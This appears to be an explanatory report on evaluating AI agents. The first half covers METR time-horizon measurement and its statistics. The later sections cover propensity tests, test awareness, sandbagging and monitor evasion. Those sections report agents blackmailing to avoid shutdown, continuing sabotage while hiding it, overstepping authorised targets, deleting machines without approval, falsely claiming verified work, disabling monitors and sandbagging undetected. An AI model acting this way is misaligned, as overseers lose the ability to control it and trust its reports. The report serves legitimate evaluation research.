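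For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's original tasks gave a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In the January note, one of the method's main authors admitted having no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because the models attempt the same tasks, but it still makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

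The bootstrap estimates how much the horizon might have changed if METR had chosen different tasks of the same kind. It doesn't account for errors in the human times or in the assumed logistic shape, though neither is exactly right.

### Common misreadings

A four-hour time horizon does not mean that the agent runs for four hours. Agents usually finish much sooner than people, partly because they often write code in one go and have less to look up.

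An agent with a 50% time horizon of four hours may be nearly certain to succeed at some four-hour tasks and nearly certain to fail at others. METR reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. The average may therefore be of little help to somebody deciding whether to give an agent a particular job.

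An agent with an eight-hour horizon on software tasks can't necessarily do a day's work in other jobs. When METR applied the same method to computer tasks that depend on vision, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the share of work an agent can take over. Some jobs are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, and an agent that needs help half as often may need more help each time, because it fails in more complicated ways.

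METR's long tasks are supposed to be single pieces of work in which each step depends on the ones before it. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems would count as a one-hour task done a thousand times rather than a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once.

### From horizons to a doubling time

METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's time horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line. A straight line here means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. If horizons double every d months, they grow by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. That factor is about 3.3 for a doubling time of 7 months, METR's original headline figure, and about 10 for a doubling time of 3.6 months.

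The answer depends on which models and tasks METR includes. The table compares Time Horizon 1.0, the original collection of 170 tasks, with Time Horizon 1.1, the enlarged collection from January 2026.

| Models released | Doubling time, 1.0 | Yearly growth | Doubling time, 1.1 | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times | 131 days | 6.9 times |
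| Since 2024 | 109 days | 10 times | 89 days | 17 times |

METR rounds 196 days to 7 months, though 196 days is closer to six and a half. The two collections give such similar results for the longest period partly because METR never ran the earliest models on the new tasks and reused those models' old figures.

They differ on the shorter periods. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. Lowering the early estimates and raising the late ones makes the trend line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so some of the apparent speed-up is due to the choice of tasks. The gap between 131 and 165 days is within the error of the original estimate. METR gives no intervals for the trends since 2024.

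For forecasting, the doubling time matters much more than any one model's horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, so a horizon of one working month (167 hours) was 3.8 doublings away. Agents would reach it in spring 2028 if the horizon doubled every 7 months, and in spring 2027 if it doubled every 3.6 months. If the 12-hour figure were twice the true value, the date would slip by only one doubling time. This is why METR lists the slope of the long-run trend first among the conclusions of its January note.

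Extending the trend line is still risky. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four trend shapes to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. All four match the past data about equally well, but their forecasts differ greatly.

The choice of a fixed 50% threshold also affects the measured trend. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead uses the longest tasks on which a model is more reliable than METR's human contractors, and finds that their length doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% measure over the same period. But the contractors had a financial reason to abandon hard tasks, so their failure rate is a poor standard for human reliability. This comparison therefore probably overstates how close models are to people and how fast they are improving.

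### Running out of hard tasks

To put an upper limit on an agent's horizon, METR needs tasks that the agent fails. Time Horizon 1.1 doubled the number of long tasks, which briefly made the upper limit more precise. With the new tasks, the top of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

The improvement did not last with Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Its estimate of about 12 hours had an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, with an upper bound 5.5 times the estimate. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that, of the 19 software engineering tasks METR thought would take people more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least sometimes and four reliably. Cotra, who works at METR, takes its success on those 14 tasks seriously, though she does not read the 12-hour estimate literally. In January,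 her median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours. By March, she thought it would be over 100 hours, if it could be measured.

No task in the collection takes longer than about 30 hours, so an upper limit of 66 hours comes from extending the curve beyond the data. An evaluator making an inability argument should still use the top of the interval. "Probably below 66 hours" is much less reassuring than "about 12 hours", but it is closer to what the data support.

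Small decisions about the calculation matter more where there is little or no data. Until 3 March 2026, METR's fit scored curves on how well they matched the results but mistakenly subtracted a penalty that grew with the square of the slope. Statisticians often use such penalties, called regularisation, to stop a model from fitting noise, but METR had no good reason to prefer shallow curves.

The penalty inflated the horizons of strong models, whose results mostly lie on the upper part of the curve. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks and there are few longer tasks to test it on. The curve falls to 50% at 7.9 hours if its slope is 0.7, and at 9.9 hours if its slope is 0.6. Correcting the mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier models' horizons.

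When METR published its result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, it added a warning to its public chart: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." The same limitation caused the very wide interval for GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and cheating made it worse. METR has since moved to a new suite with much longer tasks.

### Other ways to analyse the same results

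In its March note, METR tried many reasonable alternatives to the standard analysis. It focused on Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon the data constrained least.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Use one slope for all models | About 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Correct for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leave out the public tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes |
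| Leave out the public tasks and correct for errors | 5 hours 20 minutes |

All of these are lower than the published figure but within its confidence interval, with the last at the bottom. The middle of the interval looks too high.

Using a single slope for every model is probably the best-supported change. METR tested each method by hiding one family of tasks at a time and predicting the agent's results on it, and a single slope gave the most accurate predictions. Drew Nguyen and Fithian later repeated the comparison on 228 tasks and 26 models, and the single slope beat METR's standard method on 11 of 12 measures.

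The correction for errors in the human times is much less certain. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of its staff's estimates within a factor of four. The records also contain some obvious mistakes. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's data list the easy version of one task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

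Random errors this large tend to inflate the time horizon. Some tasks rank among the longest because somebody overestimated them, so the longest tasks are probably shorter on average than their labels, and an agent that completes them gets too much credit. To estimate the effect, METR added more random error to the human times, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero error. For Opus 4.6, this suggested that the horizon should be about a third shorter, but METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction.

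The drop from leaving out the public tasks comes almost entirely from RE-Bench, the suite of machine-learning research tasks. On four of its five tasks in the collection, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in between none and half of its runs, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. Because the tasks are public, the model may have memorised them, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects the model is just good at optimisation problems. In that case the results are genuine, but four of the 228 tasks account for more than a third of the horizon.

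ErnestScribbler calculated that counting failed human attempts, which METR's note did not address, would raise horizons rather than lower them. That reanalysis, published in November 2026, also carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final figures, which made the confidence intervals 14% wider. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one contractor and another would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. However, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

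The doubling time is so stable because it depends on the ratios between horizons. If METR's contractors all took twice as long as they should, a model listed at 2 hours would really be at 1 hour and one listed at 8 hours would really be at 4, but they would still be two doublings apart.

An error that grows with task length would not cancel in this way. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger contractors had attempted the harder tasks. If they had, those tasks would seem shorter than they should, and METR would have underestimated the growth. Guesswork about long tasks could cause an error in either direction. METR conceded in its January note that a consistent bias in its estimates for these tasks could have distorted the apparent acceleration in 2025.

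### Whether the scale has equal units

Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, doubts that even a perfect measurement of the time horizon would show how fast AI is improving. Comparing the sizes of two advances requires a scale on which each step represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming. A pupil who gets six questions right out of ten is probably better at maths than one who gets four, but nobody would call the first pupil 50% better. Lewis argues that, in the same way, every measure of AI capability can rank models but cannot show how far apart they are.

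His argument about time horizons begins with the share of METR's tasks that each model completes, regardless of how long the tasks take humans. That share has risen in a roughly straight line, with an upward bend around 2024. Each extra six percentage points corresponds to about one doubling of the time horizon, so the same progress looks steady when measured by the share of tasks completed and exponential when measured by time horizon.

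Lewis suggests that the exponential growth in time horizons may come from how long tasks take people, rather than from the models. Research on human test-taking finds that completion times rise exponentially with difficulty, and that a less able person takes some multiple of the time a more able person needs. A child who doesn't know the times tables is a little slower than an adult at 7 × 8, while the adult might need weeks for a problem that a doctoral student in mathematics solves in an afternoon. If human time grows exponentially with difficulty, a model that improves steadily will have an exponentially growing time horizon.

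He then considers the opposite view, that capability is proportional to the time horizon, and shows that it leads to an absurd result. Opus 4.5's horizon was 293 minutes after METR's correction, and Opus 4.6's was 719. The 426-minute increase would therefore be a greater advance than everything in the history of computing up to Opus 4.5. Any steady exponential has the same problem, because growth over the latest doubling always equals all the growth before it. On the 80% horizon, the step is only about 40% as large as all earlier progress, which is still hard to believe.

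Lewis also doubts the acceleration in 2024. It occurred around when models finished the very short SWAA tasks and moved on to the longer HCAST ones. If HCAST separates strong models from weak ones more sharply, a constant rate of improvement would look faster from then on. He presents this as a possibility that fits the data, not a demonstrated error.

The best reply is that a time horizon does not have to measure capability in general. Hours of human work are a real quantity with equal units and a true zero, and METR measured them separately from the models' results. If the models' success had little to do with human time, the curves would have fitted badly. Lewis accepts that the good fit is a finding and not something METR built into the definition. The growth is also a finding because, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, METR does not use release dates to calculate the horizons. The claim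 that leading agents can complete tasks twice as long as leading agents could seven months ago can therefore be true whether or not they are twice as capable in any deeper sense.

The narrower claim is often enough for safety decisions. A company deciding when to strengthen its security needs to know when agents will be able to complete a month-long attack or research project, not whether the last doubling of the time horizon was a bigger intellectual achievement than the one before.

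The reply does not justify claims about the size or acceleration of progress in capability, and Nguyen and Fithian's results count against some of them. Difficulty for AI barely changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so a model needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Rapid growth in the horizon over that range would be due more to the tasks than to improvement in the models.

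There may be a similar stretch ahead, among tasks too long for METR's original collection. Cotra observes that several people can't usefully share the debugging of a single fault, but a team can split up a month-long software project and nearly always splits up one that takes years. She compares many large projects to a school test with 100 questions that take 30 seconds each. If that is right, an agent that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage much longer ones by breaking them up and keeping good records, and its time horizon could rise sharply with little further gain in skill. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. Her colleague Tom Cunningham has proposed measuring such projects by how long a large team would need, which would at least keep work that can be done in parallel from adding to the measured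 length.

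## Measuring how agents tend to behave, and whether they know they are being tested

A time horizon doesn't show whether an agent would use a password it happened to find, or lie about its work afterwards. Evaluators have four main ways of measuring these propensities.

| Method | What the evaluator looks at | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | What a model answers about a described situation | An agent may not behave as the model answers |
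| Staged scenario | What an agent does in an invented situation where it could misbehave | Small changes to the scenario can alter the result, and the agent may recognise the test |
| Benchmark of unsafe actions | How often an agent does something unsafe across a fixed set of tasks | The score depends heavily on the tasks and attacks chosen |
| Incident record | Misbehaviour during real work or other tests | Nobody knows how many cases went unnoticed or unreported |

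### Asking the model what it would do

Questionnaires take the fewest resources of any method. The evaluator describes a situation in a few sentences and asks the model to judge an action or choose one. In TrustLLM, a widely cited example, one question casts the model as a babysitter who can either expose the child to something potentially lethal or keep the child safe and entertained.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that such answers are a poor guide to what agents do. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

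1. An agent's safety depends on how it behaves in real use.
2. A questionnaire can therefore measure safety only if a model's answers match the behaviour of agents built on that model, across the situations they will meet.
3. Agents receive different inputs from a questioned model, can take many more actions, get feedback from their surroundings, and have a scaffold that helps them plan and remember.
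4. The available evidence suggests that all of these differences affect behaviour.
5. So the answers alone do not justify conclusions about an agent's safety.

One of their examples shows how much the inputs can differ. A questionnaire might tell a model that its company will retire it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then ask whether it would. An agent in that position would see lunch plans, a fire safety policy, a list of files and a cheerful email about an upgrade. It would have to work out that the upgrade meant its replacement, and nobody would suggest that it could copy itself.

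Much of their evidence is about capability. For example, tools and better scaffolds raise scores on maths and programming problems, but this doesn't show that scaffolds change an agent's willingness to cause harm. The experiments that compare a model with an agent built on it are more convincing. Models that usually refused harmful requests in conversation often carried them out as agents, even without a jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat safety training). In another experiment, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agent tasks.

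Models also often give different answers when an evaluator rewords a question without changing its meaning. If a model predicts different behaviour for the same situation, at least one prediction must be wrong.

Questionnaires may still be useful, because one could underestimate every agent's misbehaviour and still rank the models correctly. To find out, somebody would have to give many models a questionnaire, put agents built on them in matching situations, and compare the rankings. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young acknowledge that the question is open, but their argument puts the burden of proof on anyone who uses a questionnaire as a safety test.

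### Staging an opportunity to misbehave

In a staged scenario, the evaluator gives an agent tools, a job and an opportunity to do something wrong. The evaluator doesn't have to rely on the model's predictions about itself, but still has to assume that the agent would behave similarly elsewhere. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite an experiment in which agents blackmailed company employees in up to 96% of cases to avoid being shut down. The experiment shows what agents can do under one kind of pressure, but few agents in real use face a shutdown while holding compromising information about an employee.

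The results can depend on small details of the scenario. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one set of scenarios about scheming, removing a single tool reduced the rate of scheming from 59% to 3%. Neither figure is the agent's "true" propensity to scheme, so an evaluator should vary the scenario and report the range.

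AISI used staged research jobs to test whether GPT-5.6 Sol would sabotage work on AI safety. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that AISI found no confirmed sabotage when the agent started from scratch. AISI also placed the agent in the middle of runs where sabotage had already begun. The agent actively continued the sabotage in about 1% of these runs, and in 76% of those cases it discussed the sabotage in its reasoning without telling the user. The second test lets evaluators see how an agent behaves once something has gone wrong, which might otherwise take a long time to observe.

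After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether an agent given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, while OpenAI reports 0% for GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI knew exactly which failure it wanted to prevent, and it warns in the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

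### Forty benchmarks and little agreement

Benchmarks of unsafe actions test agents on dozens or thousands of tasks instead of one carefully built scenario. Li and colleagues reviewed 40 such benchmarks, published between April 2023 and March 2026. Nine focus on groups of agents, seven on an agent's memory, six on privacy, and six on autonomy and control. None focuses mainly on robustness, such as whether an agent remains safe when someone rewords its instructions.

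Only six of these benchmarks directly test for tendencies such as scheming or resisting shutdown. Most measure something other than propensity as this report uses the word. Seventeen test how an agent responds to a harmful request or to malicious material in its surroundings, and nine test interactions between agents. The rest mostly put the agent under pressure from its task or incentives, which can also reveal what it tends to do unprompted.

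The benchmarks' methods are also narrow. Thirty-four run in simple sandboxes, and 26 give the agent only a fixed set of tools. Twenty-four measure safety without measuring whether the agent can do its job, so an agent that refuses everything, or is too incompetent to do damage, can still score very well.

Li and colleagues compared 12 models on four benchmarks to find out whether their results agree. In AgentHarm, a user asks outright for something harmful. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. ODCV-Bench gives the agent a performance target that it can reach more easily by breaking rules. The table shows the rate of unsafe results for five of the models.

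| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Not completed | 92% | 42% | 16% |

Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues measured how well the rankings from all four benchmarks agreed using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no overall agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). The result was 0.10. Four random rankings would give 0.25 on average, so there was no sign of agreement.

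The result is weaker evidence of disagreement than it looks. On InjecAgent, 10 of the 12 models scored 0%, so the benchmark could hardly rank them. On AgentHarm, most models' scores were too close to separate reliably with 50 samples.

The AgentDojo figures also need checking, because three leading models fell for every attack on one prompt-injection benchmark and for none on another, which is odd. Li and colleagues consider the vulnerability genuine because models ranked similarly across AgentDojo's different work settings, but a scoring error could produce equally consistent rankings. W depends heavily on AgentDojo, and would rise above 0.5 if that benchmark's ranking were reversed and the other published scores were left unchanged.

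Even if that were corrected, there would be no reason to expect full agreement, because refusing a criminal's request, ignoring a hidden instruction and obeying the rules under pressure are different behaviors. A company that needs an agent to read untrusted email should look at prompt injection results rather than an overall "safety" ranking.

### Risky-Bench and OpenSkillRisk

*Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests for safety failures during ordinary work. Its agents order food, help customers in shops and book travel in a simulated environment. The researchers turned general principles, such as protecting the user's interests, into 15 specific rules, then altered normal tasks to try to make the agent break one. In one task, false product information leads an agent to order food containing an allergen, despite having information about the user's allergy.

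The alterations enter through five routes: the user's instructions, the surroundings, the agent's memory, the output of its tools, and its governing instructions. Each of the three settings has 50 tasks per route, for a total of 750. A language model judged whether the agent had broken the rule, and two people checked each judgement, correcting fewer than 5%.

The attacks succeeded in 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on which of seven agents they targeted. These averages combine very different threats. In the shop setting, malicious text in the agent's surroundings succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in 16% of tasks. Attacks through tools or governing instructions succeeded more than 80% of the time against several other agents. Someone who can rewrite an agent's governing instructions already largely controls it, so those failures are weak evidence of what the agent would do by itself. The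 same agents would have had a much lower average on a benchmark with fewer tasks of that kind.

*OpenSkillRisk* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) takes its hazards from existing skills, which are packages of instructions and code that a user can add to an agent, often from a public marketplace. The researchers collected 175,891 skills, used automated filters to find 1,799 risky candidates, and had people check the 263 in the final set. Of these, 139 are malicious and 124 are dangerous only in some circumstances, such as when the agent follows the skill beyond what the user asked for.

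Each skill comes with a harmless request, invented user files and a safe way to do the job. Fake versions of outside services record what the agent tries to do without letting it cause damage. The researchers measured how often the agent took an unsafe action. They also measured how often it warned the user, because a warning can still help after the action.

Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code acted unsafely least often, in 17.1% of tasks, and gave warnings in 78.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro in Google's coding product acted unsafely most often, in 52.9% of tasks, and gave warnings in 19.8%. The choice of product mattered less in the two direct comparisons available. DeepSeek V3.2 acted unsafely in 33.5% of tasks in Codex and 30.0% in Claude Code, and GLM 5.1 did so in 18.6% and 20.9%, respectively.

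Some agents recognised a risk and took the unsafe action anyway. That supports Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, since a model that can identify a danger in a questionnaire may still act unsafely during a task. The 17% failure rate applies only when the agent already has a risky skill, so it is not the rate for ordinary use. The filters picked out about 1% of the marketplace skills as candidates.

### How METR grades incidents

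METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR started the list for its Frontier Risk Report and has added to it since. The list excludes cases from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Eighteen cases come from METR's own capability evaluations, 24 from public documents, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR believes that most of the public cases happened during real use.

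METR grades each case on two scales. Overreach measures how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, for example by escaping a sandbox or using resources it was not meant to have. Deceptiveness covers what it did to avoid detection or hide the evidence, such as lying to the user.

Two examples in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 show why it helps to separate overreach from deception. In the first, which is mainly overreach, a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines. When the agent could not find them, it ran a destructive clean-up on three others without asking, and later admitted that work might have been lost. The other example is mainly deception, because the agent wrote in a research draft that it had verified an equation when it knew it had not.

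Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers behaviour within the task's bounds. Higher tiers involve getting past routine security or monitoring, and the highest involves resisting an active investigation or an attempt to shut the agent down. Claude Opus 4.7 then places each case within its tier. It scores overreach by how hard it would be for a person to achieve the same thing, and deceptiveness by how hard the behaviour would be to discover reliably. Seven of the cases involve Opus 4.7 itself, so a different grader would be a useful check.

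Twenty-five of the 44 cases involve both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. The agent never effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all of the cases.

The list cannot show how common such behaviour is. METR selected its own 18 cases from more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating, and chose them because they seemed interesting. Anthropic's system cards supplied 21 of the 24 public cases, which probably reflects how much Anthropic publishes. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

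Despite these gaps, METR relied on incidents in its Frontier Risk Report and put little weight on propensity benchmarks or artificial demonstrations of misbehaviour. This was reasonable, because METR wanted to know what agents working inside AI companies would do, and an agent that took credentials without permission during real work is more direct evidence of that than one that did so in an invented dilemma. Benchmark scores also vary with the choice of tools and attacks, and an agent may behave differently if it suspects a test. But incidents are better evidence that a behaviour occurs than that it doesn't, so an evaluator who found no incidents would need other evidence.

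### Recognising a test

Evaluators usually detect test awareness by searching a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. OpenAI uses a language model to look for a broader behaviour it calls metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the work. This monitor also rates, from 0 to 100, how badly the metagaming undermines the test. A model that thinks about the hidden checks in a programming test may get a misleading score, but the same thoughts might be irrelevant if the evaluator only wants to know whether the model can write in capital letters.

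Test awareness can make an agent look better or worse than it is. An agent may behave well because it suspects that someone is watching, or carelessly because it thinks nothing in the environment is real. Suppose an agent never lies when it suspects a test but lies in 2% of runs otherwise. If it suspects a test in half of the runs, the evaluator will measure a rate of 1%. Discarding the runs in which it mentions the test will help only if it usually mentions its suspicions.

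The system card gives several recent measurements of how often models did so.

| Evaluator | Model | Type of test | Samples with stated test awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | A GPT-5.5 checkpoint | Alignment | 43% |
| Apollo Research | GPT-5.6 Sol | Alignment | 16% |
| AISI | GPT-5.6 Sol | Sabotage, starting from scratch | 3.2% |
| AISI | GPT-5.6 Sol | Sabotage already under way | 9% |

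The drop from 43% to 16% could mean that GPT-5.6 Sol recognises fewer tests, or that it recognises them without writing that it does. OpenAI, however, found slightly more metagaming in GPT-5.6 Sol than in GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. Both results can be true because they cover different tests and metagaming is a broader category, but together they show no clear trend.

The problem affects models from more than one developer. In May 2026, Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of test awareness that Apollo Research had observed, according to Apollo's *Scheming research*.

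### Making tests harder to recognise

One remedy is to make the tasks more realistic, with ordinary clutter, plausible files and no obvious moral dilemma. An evaluator can check how realistic they are by showing a language model a real run and a staged one and asking which is real. If the model cannot tell them apart, it will be right about half the time. Even then, an agent working inside the scenario may still recognize the test, because it can investigate its surroundings.

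OpenAI tests new models on real traffic, a method it calls deployment simulation. It takes past conversations with an older model, removes the last reply and has the new model write a replacement. Another model then labels any misbehaviour. Because the requests came from real users, they do not look like tests, and OpenAI found almost no metagaming in the new model's replies.

Agents are harder to replay because their actions change files and other systems. OpenAI uses a separate model to simulate tool responses, drawing on the original code and records of earlier tool use. When GPT-5.6 Sol had to pick the real run from pairs of one real and one simulated run, it chose the simulated one 42% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected from guessing.

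In replays of ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol was about 30% less likely than GPT-5.5 to misrepresent whether it had completed its work. But in replays of coding work inside OpenAI, it was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling a monitor. This is further evidence that good behaviour in conversation does not reliably carry over to agents.

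*GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports that the rate of these serious actions was about 0.25%. The article describes this as 1 in 400 coding tasks, but OpenAI judged only the final turn of each replay, so the rate over a whole task with many turns could be higher.

Replays have other limits. When OpenAI used GPT-5.5 to replay GPT-5.5's own conversations, the estimates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT were typically off by a factor of 1.5. A replay also starts from a situation that another model may have created, so it can miss problems that build up through the new model's own decisions. Replays require private records of how people use the model, which outside evaluators rarely have.

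Evaluators with access to a model's internal activity can train a probe to detect test awareness. A probe is a small classifier that detects a particular pattern in that activity, and it is trained on examples in which the model does and does not recognise a test. Evaluators can also try suppressing the pattern and running the test again. If the agent then behaves worse, its good behaviour probably depended on recognising the test. However, it is hard to confirm that the pattern represents test awareness and not something associated with it, such as an unusual style of prompt.

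### Looking for deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging affects capability tests much as test awareness affects propensity tests. The UK AI Security Institute found that some models can sandbag when instructed to. Such models may sandbag only on dangerous tasks and perform normally on harmless ones, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitors.

The institute compared monitors that read a model's reasoning and answers with probes that examine its internal activity. On small models, the probes worked well at every difficulty level, while the monitors became less accurate as tasks got harder. Both were less accurate on a larger model doing a more complex task with tools. One likely reason is that models make more unintentional mistakes on hard tasks, and these are difficult to distinguish from deliberate ones.

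Evaluators can fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on selected examples, to make it sandbag and then test whether the monitors detect it. The institute found that models trained to imitate weaker models were harder to detect than models it had told to underperform. Evaluators can also fine-tune a suspected model on correct answers. If its score rises sharply after very little training, the model probably had the ability all along. A slow rise is harder to interpret because the training may have taught the model something new.

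The institute looked for spontaneous sandbagging by running an automated monitor over more than 2,700 transcripts from its past tests. The monitor found no cases where a model reasoned about underperforming on purpose, although in a few cases a model noticed the evaluation and acted differently. This is reassuring about models that write down their plans, but the monitor could have missed a model that intended to underperform without writing it down.

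Earlier in 2025, Apollo Research had found sandbagging in a situation it staged to give the model a reason to sandbag. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes GPT-5 underperforming to avoid having capabilities removed, so that it could better achieve a long-term goal. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the institute's result, which came from searching ordinary test runs, because a model might well sandbag only when given a reason to.

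Apollo's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol were more encouraging. When Apollo gave the model an incentive to answer questions incorrectly, its accuracy did not drop. But in another sandbagging test, the model was completely wrong about the purpose of the evaluation in about 70% of samples. Apparent honesty on such a test is weak evidence, because a model that misunderstands the test's purpose may see no reason to hide its ability.

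The evidence for the next model, GPT-6 Astra, is more worrying. When OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors, it could sandbag without being detected. This doesn't show that the model tends to sandbag without being asked, but a search that finds no sandbagging is much less informative if we know the model can hide it from that kind of search.

### Whether fewer misdeeds are good news

The simplest explanation for a fall in observed misbehaviour is that training worked. Developers know about many of these failures and have strong reasons to fix them. An agent that stops overstepping its limits in some situations is safer in those situations, even if nobody knows whether it has improved in others.

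A fall in observed misbehaviour could also mean that agents have become better at avoiding detection. For this reason, METR (2026) found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring and would worry if it fell sharply. METR credited OpenAI with monitoring its internal use of the model, sharing incidents and not training the model's reasoning to look harmless, since such training could teach it to conceal its intentions. In some of the incidents, the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence, which gives the worry about concealment some basis.

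METR's reassurance is limited because catching clumsy misbehaviour does not show that a monitor would catch careful misbehaviour, which is the kind most likely to be missing from the record. AISI found that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes anticipated checks and took more sophisticated steps than GPT-5.5 to avoid them. Monitors with access to its reasoning remained effective, but those with access only to its actions were much less reliable.

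GPT-6 Astra comes close to the case METR warned about. It never overstepped in the test where GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, but OpenAI also found it better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Both changes could have innocent causes. A model with nothing to hide, for example, would also write fewer incriminating things. But Apollo's research gives another reason for caution, because it found that the reinforcement learning that developers use in production makes models more inclined to seek whatever they believe the grader rewards.

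An evaluator can partly separate the two explanations by checking whether the fall also appears in replayed traffic and real use, where agents have less reason to suspect a test. The evaluator can also plant known cases of misbehaviour in the records, including subtle ones, and check whether the monitors catch as many as they did for the previous model. If they do, and the fall also appears outside the tests that the developer trained for, real improvement becomes the more likely explanation. METR argues that this kind of checking requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which traditional pre-release evaluations do not provide.

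## What outside tests show about software and AI research work

By December 2026, agents could complete some software projects that would take a skilled person weeks, and the best model in one outside test chose machine-learning experiments more efficiently than human experts. But when testers asked agents to invent a new training method, the agents produced nothing comparable to recent human work. Models also did worse on tasks that people had to judge than on tasks that a program could score. An agent would need all of these abilities to automate AI research.

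### METR's November 2026 update

METR's update of 20 November, by Kinniment and colleagues, covers public models and the abilities most relevant to speeding up AI research. According to Newsroom America, which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, some of these abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

The new suite's tasks are much longer than the old one's, so even strong models fail some of them. But Newsroom America describes the lengths of these tasks as estimates, and METR had already relied on estimates for most of the longest tasks in its January collection. If METR overestimates how long the new tasks take people, it will also overestimate the strongest models' time horizons.

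METR's original headline figure for the doubling time was seven months. Newsroom America gives four months for METR's original chart, but the faster rates come from more recent models.

METR also added tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR calls the performance of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Newsroom America reports that METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Both statements could be true if the bar is lower than what METR would want for its own work. METR's wording suggests that models improved over the year, but not that they can replace an experienced evaluation designer.

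In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This is relevant to AI research because researchers often have to assess an argument before any experiment can settle it, especially when predicting the risks of future systems.

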